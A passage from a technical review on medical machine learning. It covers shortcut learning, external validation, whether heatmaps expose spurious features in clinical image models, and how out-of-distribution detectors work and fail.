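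### What would identify a shortcut

The experiments above suggest a different check for each cause:

| Possible cause | A check that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Keep all images of each patient or lesion in one set, then retrain |
| Changed disease rates | Compare results separately for patients with and without the disease |
| Poor threshold | Compare AUROC as well as accuracy, then choose a threshold on local patients |
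| A different definition of the disease | Relabel both groups of patients by the same rules |
| A shortcut | Vary the link between the suspected feature and the disease while keeping the rest fixed |

Several causes can operate together, so fixing one doesn't rule out the others. The last check is the hardest because someone first has to suspect the feature. At Mount Sinai, nobody noticed the reversed images until after a network had used them to distinguish between the departments.

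Checking a model for a shortcut also does not show how many features it uses. The pneumonia networks could rely on the hospital together with many signs of disease, and a network that used only one reliable sign might transfer well to new hospitals. None of these accuracy figures measure the fidelity of explanations.

### How large is the usual drop?

*Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* (2022) reports that most newly proposed risk models do worse on external patients. No single figure is typical for the size of the drop, which depends heavily on what counts as external.

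In a small experiment in *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (2026), Neo trained a standard image network on small X-rays of children from Guangzhou and obtained an AUROC of 0.97. The network scored 0.95 on another version of the data from the same hospital and 0.75 on a North American radiology dataset consisting mostly of adults. Someone could report either of the last two scores as external validation, although the 0.95 result hardly involves a new population.

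The larger drop has several possible causes. The patients were older, the scanners were different, and the radiologists had marked cloudy areas of the lung instead of recording pneumonia. The training images had also been shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and then enlarged, so they lacked detail that the new images had.

Neo then retrained only the network's last layer on 400 of the new images. The AUROC rose from 0.746 to 0.763, a much smaller improvement than last-layer retraining brought on Waterbirds. The network may not have encoded the features needed to recognise pneumonia in adults, but two passes through 400 images may also have been too little training to test this.

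Measurements from other kinds of scan can change for similar reasons. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* (Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes how numerical features of tumours on CT scans vary with tube voltage, slice thickness and reconstruction method. The same tumour can therefore give a model different inputs at two hospitals. Shape features tend to be more stable than brightness or texture features.

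Some models do perform well at new hospitals, including Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system developed at Duke University Hospital. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) reports that it was tested on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) describes its performance across health systems as strong but adds that such results remain uncommon. Zech and colleagues point out that a model can even score higher externally than internally, for instance if it learns from noisy labels and is then tested on clear cases that a doctor has selected. The X-ray classifier that improved in Hanoi apparently benefited from cleaner labels in a similar way.

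If only the mix of patients has changed, a hospital may be able to adapt a model without finding new features. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, gave earlier patients more weight in training if they resembled recent ones. They tried this on Swedish records of 166,394 heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days.

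The models were compared by calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With few recent patients and a partial shift, the reweighted model had a slope of 0.98, better than models that used all patients equally or only the recent ones. With enough recent patients, a model trained on them alone did slightly better than the reweighted model (0.95 against 0.92). Reweighting can only use earlier patients who resemble the new ones, and it brought no clear advantage when the shift was complete. In that case, both approaches had a slope of 0.77 with few recent patients.

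## Do explanations reveal the shortcuts that clinical models use?

In controlled experiments, explanations have been better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at exposing an unknown one. They might still help people notice shortcuts they had not suspected. If a heatmap highlights the technician's marker instead of the lungs, for example, a hospital knows what to test. Two well-known studies used explanations to expose dangerous rules.

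### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they relied on.

Many of the published networks had been trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, taking 408 X-rays from an online collection of images from journal articles and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from NIH. An image's source therefore almost determined its label. Some methods for preventing shortcuts train a network to ignore each image's source, but here that would also have meant ignoring the disease. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such techniques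 do not work when the association between source and label is perfect.

The researchers also built a dataset that seemed fairer, in which all the images came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested each network on both.

| Training data | AUROC on new images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
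| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks in the first row lost about half their advantage over guessing, and those in the second row about 60%. The Valencia data had shortcuts too. For example, the beam entered from the front in 58% of the images with COVID-19 but 5% of those without.

Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The two datasets might otherwise have defined COVID-19 differently, since an infected patient can have a normal X-ray.

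The researchers then made heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges or the diaphragm. To look for other differences, the researchers trained another kind of network to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays that resembled the positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. These alterations usually changed the original classifiers' predictions.

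Finally, they edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network also relied on other features of that image. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays, also raised the predicted probability of COVID-19.

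DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test alone can miss such shortcuts. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it in either. Some of the remaining AUROC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease, though they did not measure that share directly.

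Before this audit, the researchers knew that the data came from separate sources, and Zech and colleagues had warned about text on X-rays. The heatmaps suggested particular features to test, and the edited images then showed that the network used them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The other success involved a model that people could read directly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used it to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model adds up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, and anyone can plot a contribution to see how it changes the predicted risk. In this model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death.

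The pattern was real because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. To illustrate with invented numbers, 15% of patients with asthma might die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. The records would contain only the 5% and 11% rates, so an accurate model would learn that asthma predicts a lower risk of death. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

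A 1990s project on pneumonia risk had found the same rule with a different readable method. Its researchers decided against a more accurate neural network, partly because it might have learned other dangerous rules that nobody could see. With the additive model, Caruana and colleagues could remove or correct the asthma term.

The explanation was completely faithful because it was the model itself. The danger was that the model would become less accurate once the hospital changed its treatment. Someone could spot the problem without suspecting asthma in advance, but they had to read the list of contributions and know enough medicine to see that the one for asthma was wrong. This is much easier when a feature has a name like "asthma" than when it is a pattern of pixels.

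### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations expose shortcuts that the user has no reason to suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

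To find out which networks had learned the shortcut, they added the same artefact to test images that a network had assigned to other classes. They called a network defective if this switched its answer to the chosen class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class. They then tried three kinds of explanation:

- heatmaps, made by four methods
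- concept scores, which measure how strongly an output responds to a concept that the user illustrates with example images
- rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction

When the researchers knew which artefact to look for, heatmaps and concept scores both detected the tag and the stripes, but neither reliably detected the blur. Concept scores for ordinary features, such as the wrist, did not differ detectably between normal and defective networks, so a user had to think to test the tag itself. The rankings helped only if the user started from an image that contained the artefact.

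Heatmaps also raised false alarms. The researchers compared each heatmap of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a score of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. These are the averages over the four methods:

| Task | Network that uses the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Arthritis | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

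For dog breeds, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much for normal networks, which did not rely on it, as for networks that did. The normal networks had trained on images without the added tag, so the tagged images were out-of-distribution for them. Their heatmaps were misleading on these unfamiliar inputs, but reliance on the tag cannot be the cause because they had not learned that shortcut. The tag may still have affected their scores without changing many of their answers.

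The researchers also compared heatmaps from normal and defective networks on images without a tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know what to look for. They concluded that such a user would not notice the defect from these heatmaps. The evidence is mixed. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to weak on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But a user with only one network can't make this comparison, and a difference would not show which network was defective.

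In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
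| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps and concept scores made unwarned participants less enthusiastic about the defective network, but their ratings only fell to about 3, which is neutral. Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the network.

### Can a computer read the explanations better?

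In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. For each artefact, they used simple images of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from. They tested the classifier on explanations from networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

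With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98% of the time on another. In the second set, it was nearly as accurate on images that contained no artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to the shortcut. People would see nothing unusual in the heatmaps for those images.

This is good evidence that the information exists, but the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut and 70 without it, so the shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense. A hospital that could supply such examples would already know which shortcut to test for. The results don't show whether a classifier trained on tags and stripes could recognise a network that relies on something else, such as the scanner.

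### Heatmaps and conspicuous features

A heatmap can highlight a shortcut for a reason unrelated to the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, investigated this with photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks under three conditions:

- the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
- it appeared on half of each
- it never appeared

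Networks from the first condition used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the other two conditions showed no comparable drop.

The researchers then applied five common attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, however the network had been trained. In the first two conditions, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods assigned the watermark even more importance in networks that had never encountered one than in the others. An edge-detection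 filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Reversing the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low, left the networks' accuracy about the same. But two of the methods, and a third in most conditions, now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. The scale may matter because some attribution methods multiply a pixel's effect by its distance from a baseline value.

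Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not how well it predicts the label. This doesn't prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful. A network trained with watermarks on half of all images may use the watermark to infer what lies beneath it, and a watermark may disrupt the output of a network trained without them. In either case, the watermark's pixels could affect the output without serving as a shortcut. But a person looking for shortcuts would be misled whether or not the heatmaps were faithful. The researchers tested one common type of network with the attribution methods' default settings, so other networks or settings might give better results.

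This also weakens the evidence from the COVID-19 heatmaps. Left-right markers are usually bright letters on a dark background, so a heatmap might highlight them even if the network did not rely on them. The marker swap avoids this problem because it measured the network's output directly.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Even an explanation that highlights the right region may not help if people follow the model anyway. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study in JAMA, which asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also received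 heatmaps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs related to bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows, in percentage points:

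| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

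Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not reduce the harm. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means, and called for better tools. A highlighted collarbone shows which part of the image the model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out that the model is estimating age. Many may not have been looking for such a shortcut. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

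Later studies also found small or uncertain benefits from explanations, though they tested somewhat different questions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when heatmaps were added to the predictions, but the last increase was not statistically significant. This result suggests that heatmaps add little when the AI is helpful, but it doesn't show whether they expose a shortcut.

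In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 if they received an explanation with the prediction, and by 0.056 if they received only the prediction. Confidence moved in the right direction, but the standard errors were large. The AI's errors were also ordinary classifier mistakes, and a systematic shortcut could be harder to notice, or easier if the same reader saw it repeatedly.

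### Better methods and trained readers

One reply to these results is that the methods are still crude, and better ones could indeed help in some cases. Adebayo and colleagues note that a method that divides images into segments and groups similar segments could discover a hospital tag without anyone naming it first. They expect it to miss a blurred background, which is not a separate object.

The image-altering networks in the COVID-19 study are another promising approach, because they can show differences that nobody thought to look for. However, they learn how two sets of images differ, and the classifier may not use those differences. Someone has to judge which differences are medically irrelevant and then test whether the classifier uses them. The 2026 review also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted altered images of this kind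 more than LIME or another heatmap method. Greater trust would be harmful if the model relied on a shortcut that the images did not show.

Jabbour's trial doesn't settle whether trained readers would do better, because so many of its clinicians were unaware of the problem. But a warning was not enough in Adebayo's study, where the median rating of the defective network stayed at 3 among people who saw heatmaps. Professional experience may not be enough either. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers who received AI feedback. This evidence is weak because accuracy was low overall and participants viewed the images on their own devices.

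The readers who succeeded with the COVID-19 networks did have unusual training. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes DeGrave and Janizek as medical students working towards doctorates in computer science. They also knew how the datasets had been assembled, could run hundreds of networks on thousands of images, and could edit an image to see whether the prediction changed. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't do any of this, however well trained. Training and better heatmaps are therefore more likely to help the people who audit a model before a hospital adopts it than the clinicians who use it afterwards.

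## How can a system detect an input unlike its training data?

A clinician can seldom tell from one heatmap that an input is unlike the model's training data, so researchers have tried to detect such inputs with software. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike the training data each input is and flags the high scores. A hospital can then treat the model's answer to a flagged image, and any explanation of that answer, with more caution.

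A flag doesn't mean that the answer or the explanation is wrong. In Eshbaugh's house-price experiment, the surrogate fitted the network as well for the richest homes as for familiar ones. Staff don't need a detector to check a surrogate, since they can compare its output with the model's. Detectors matter more for heatmaps, and for judging accuracy when the right answers aren't known yet.

### Near and far inputs

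*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. A semantic shift introduces a class the model never learned, such as an aeroplane for a classifier of cats and dogs. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer stays the same, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs. Benchmarks mostly test semantic shifts, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector would notice a covariate shift, such as images from a new scanner.

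Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Photographs of house numbers are far from this data, while those in CIFAR-100, which show 100 other kinds of animal and object, are near it. One detector scored inputs by the spread of the network's output probabilities. Its AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, was 0.944 on the house numbers and 0.894 on CIFAR-100.

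The gap can be much larger for text. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on words from tweets but only 0.61 on words from blogs, which are closer in style to a newspaper. Medical systems also face easy cases. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system that flags images of other body parts.

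### Setting a threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar data, at the score that 95% of held-out familiar inputs fall below. They then measure the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also fall below the threshold. Researchers call this FPR95 because they treat "familiar" as the positive class. A detector that scores inputs at random has a miss rate of 95%.

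A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a standard detector on six sets of unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 0.909, but it missed 51% of the images.

Neither figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a detector misses 33% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, it catches 67 of them but also flags 495 familiar images, so only about 12% of its alarms are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the share of unfamiliar inputs.

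### Scores from the model's output

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging an input if the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with the name "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method, called maximum softmax probability, as a baseline that is still hard to beat.

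The method relies on a model giving its answer a lower probability when the input is unfamiliar. Models often do this on average, but the probabilities alone can be badly misleading. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91% when shown random noise. The detector still separated this noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

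Softmax also discards information. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, −6 and −6, since only the differences matter. Liu and colleagues therefore use a score that keeps the overall level, which they call the energy:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The energy is about −10 for the first set of logits and −4 for the second, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. In one of the paper's examples, a network gave its chosen class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

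Across the six sets of images, the energy score lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, and AUROC fell for house numbers and for close-ups of textures.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so energy reflects how common an input is. But the usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because raising every logit for an input by the same amount changes the energy but leaves the loss the same. Both methods also depend only on the logits, so they can't respond to anything that doesn't affect the logits.

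### Distances between activations

Other detectors use the activations just before the logits, written z here. The Mahalanobis method finds the average activations μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together within classes. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training inputs vary little. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and all clouds have the same shape. It works poorly if a class has several separate clusters, because the class average may lie in the empty space between them.

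Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption. They store the activations of the training inputs and use the score

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored example. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a few odd training examples. But the method needs enough examples to cover the familiar region, and it treats all directions alike unless someone rescales them.

### How a missing feature hides an odd input

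Both kinds of distance depend on which features the activations carry. Suppose the training data have two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is then

d² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

| Input | Distance using both features | Distance using x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | √(0.8 / 0.19) ≈ 2.1 | 2 |
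| (2, −2) | √(15.2 / 0.19) ≈ 8.9 | 2 |

Each value in the input (2, −2) is ordinary by itself, but the combination is unusual because the two features nearly always have the same sign. If the features follow bell curves, a threshold that accepts 99% of the training data is about 3.0 with both features, so the detector accepts (2, 2) and flags (2, −2). If the model keeps only x₁, the threshold is about 2.6 and both inputs pass. No other threshold would separate them, since the detector receives the same value for both.

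This can hide a faulty explanation, such as one that uses the correlated variable x₂ to predict the output of a model that returns x₁. At (2, −2), the model returns 2 and the explanation predicts −2, but a detector that uses only the model's activations does not flag the input. The model's narrow features prevent the detector from flagging an input that would expose the explanation's error, but they did not cause that error.

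An omitted branch is easier to detect in principle. For example, if a model processes close-up photographs differently, its activations must carry information about whether a photograph is a close-up.

The example also suggests that detectors should do better with activations than with outputs. Kirichenko and colleagues showed with Waterbirds that a network can encode features that hardly influence its answers. A detector can use those features only if it reads the activations rather than just the logits.

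### Birds, backgrounds and bald men

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested the effect of shortcuts on detection. They trained networks on Waterbirds and varied how often the background matched the bird. At 50%, the background says nothing about the bird. They then tested an energy detector on landscapes without birds and on unrelated images. These are the miss rates:

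| Test images | Background matches 50% of training birds | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Unrelated scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

As expected, the networks used the background. At one setting, they classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds.

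However, the detector missed 60% of the empty landscapes even when the background was useless for predicting the bird. Most of the difficulty therefore arose because these landscapes resembled the training images, not because of the shortcut. The rise from 60% to 74% is also uncertain, because the researchers trained only four networks per setting, whose results varied by about 12 percentage points. The rise for unrelated scenes is clearer evidence that shortcuts impair detection.

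Ming and colleagues also compared detectors, adding a second task in which networks classified a person's hair as grey or not. Most of the grey-haired people in the training images were men, and the unfamiliar images included bald men.

| Detector | Empty landscapes | Unrelated images, bird task | Bald men | Unrelated images, hair task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
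| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |

Switching from the softmax score to the Mahalanobis score almost eliminated the misses on unrelated images, so the networks had encoded much information about those images that the softmax score did not reflect. The switch hardly helped with empty landscapes and bald men, which share a prominent feature with the training data.

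A theorem in the same paper shows how confident a classifier can be about such inputs. Suppose a classifier adds evidence from the object to evidence from the background, and both classes are equally common. If the object provides no evidence either way, the classifier gives one class the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2βs)),

where s is the strength of the background signal and β is a positive constant. With β = 1, a signal of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. A strong enough background can therefore produce any level of confidence short of certainty, though the theorem doesn't show how often such backgrounds occur.

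### Detecting what is absent

According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors that use logits work mainly because unfamiliar objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of activations. Suppose fur, ears and a snout each add 3 to the logit for "dog". A dog scores 9 and a teapot scores 0, so the detector flags the teapot even though the network has no feature for spouts or handles.

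The hypothesis predicts both false alarms and missed detections. A dog behind a fence with only its ears showing scores 3 and may cause a false alarm. The system would miss a wolf, and it would also miss a teapot next to a dog because the dog supplies all the familiar features.

Experiments support this account. On CIFAR-10, images of known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with six for new classes. In another test, blurring the main object in familiar images reduced a detector's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that unfamiliar images were harder to detect if they shared more features with the training images. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that resemble known ones so closely that networks confuse the two with high confidence.

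If detectors miss unfamiliar inputs because the network lacks features for them, learning more features should help. Researchers tested this by training networks on either 10 or 90 classes of CIFAR-100, then using the largest logit among the same 10 classes to detect images from the remaining 10. Training on 90 classes instead of 10 raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This is some of the best evidence that narrow features harm detection, because the scoring method stayed the same. But the extra classes came from the same dataset as the ones being detected, so the benefit might be smaller for less similar objects.

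Mahalanobis distance did much worse in this test, with an AUROC of 0.588 even after the extra training, although it had been excellent at detecting unrelated images in the Waterbirds experiment. Here the new classes were close to the training data, and a method that uses every activation can miss a small relevant difference among many irrelevant ones.

### Feature collapse

In the two-feature example, dropping x₂ moves (2, −2) onto an ordinary training input. Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with two clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters ended up on top of the training data.

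One remedy is to require the network to keep different inputs apart. For any inputs a and b, with activations z(a) and z(b), the requirement is

K_L · d(a, b) ≤ d(z(a), z(b)) ≤ K_U · d(a, b),

where d is distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The left side prevents collapse. The network that keeps only x₁ violates it, because (2, 2) and (2, −2) are 4 apart as inputs and 0 apart afterwards. The right side prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the activations. In practice, developers encourage both with layers that add their result to their input and a limit on how much each layer can stretch distances.

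van Amersfoort and colleagues compared networks with and without this constraint on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They used two methods whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Without the constraint, the methods had AUROCs of 0.498 and 0.876. With it, they had 0.959 and 0.958. The unconstrained networks also had a different design, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers proved that the training objective of these methods itself encourages collapse, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary classifiers.

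Mukhoti and colleagues found overlap in ordinary classifiers too. They trained networks on handwritten digits and measured how densely the activations of training examples surrounded those of each test image. In two older network designs, images of clothing fell in regions as dense as those of digits. A newer design with the constraint separated the clothing from the digits.

Ordinary testing can't reveal feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with networks that have the same test accuracy, although only some of them have collapsed features. The distance constraint is also not a reliable remedy. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), it improved detection on simple tasks, but not significantly on more complex ones. Some features collapsed even when training required the network to reconstruct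 its input.

### Why a foreign image can look likely

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and needs no labels. It assigns each input a density p(x), so −log p(x) is an obvious score for how unlike the training data an input is. Nothing in the model's training leads it to ignore a feature just because a classifier doesn't need it.

Yet Li and colleagues cite findings by Nalisnick and others that generative models can assign a higher probability density to images from another dataset than to images like those they were trained on. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher density to images of house numbers, whose pixels vary less.

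Even a perfect model can assign a higher density to foreign inputs than to familiar ones if the foreign inputs vary less. Suppose familiar inputs have 1,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Apart from a constant, −log p(x) is half the sum of the squared features, so it is about 500 for a typical familiar input. If the foreign inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, their score is about 125, so the detector rates all of them as more familiar than the training data.

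The density is highest at the centre, where every feature is 0, but almost no familiar input lies near it. One response is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. This would work here, but it fails if unfamiliar inputs have ordinary densities.

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute this explanation of the failures on images and attribute them instead to poor density estimates. This is plausible because an accurate model of animal and vehicle images should assign almost no density to images of house numbers.

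Li and colleagues argue that better estimates of p(x) still wouldn't be enough, because detection depends on the ratio p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x). Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre far to the left flags the highest values, for an AUROC of about 0.92.

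Real activations gave a similar result. Fitting a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each ImageNet class, then deliberately worsening the fit by making the distributions more spherical, steadily improved detection. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, also detected unfamiliar images very poorly.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

A classifier has little reason to learn features that only distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure gives it one by adding unfamiliar examples to training. With ℓ as the usual loss, the network minimises

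E_familiar[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), u)],

where u gives every class the same probability and α sets how much the outliers count. The network learns to answer familiar inputs correctly and to be as unsure as possible about outliers.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, training with a very large collection of web images reduced the average miss rate from 51% to 8.5%. A variant that trained the energy directly reduced it to 3.3%.

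The method assumes that the outliers used in training resemble those that will arrive later. Li and colleagues tested a related method by adding an "unseen" class to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines. They trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make a model less accurate. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved for most kinds of new object, but accuracy on altered versions of the familiar objects fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to give low confidence to many inputs that it should have classified. A hospital with a new scanner could be worse off with such a detector than with none.

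### What no detector can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, no detector can guarantee better results than guessing. The new inputs could always be of a kind that the detector treats as ordinary.

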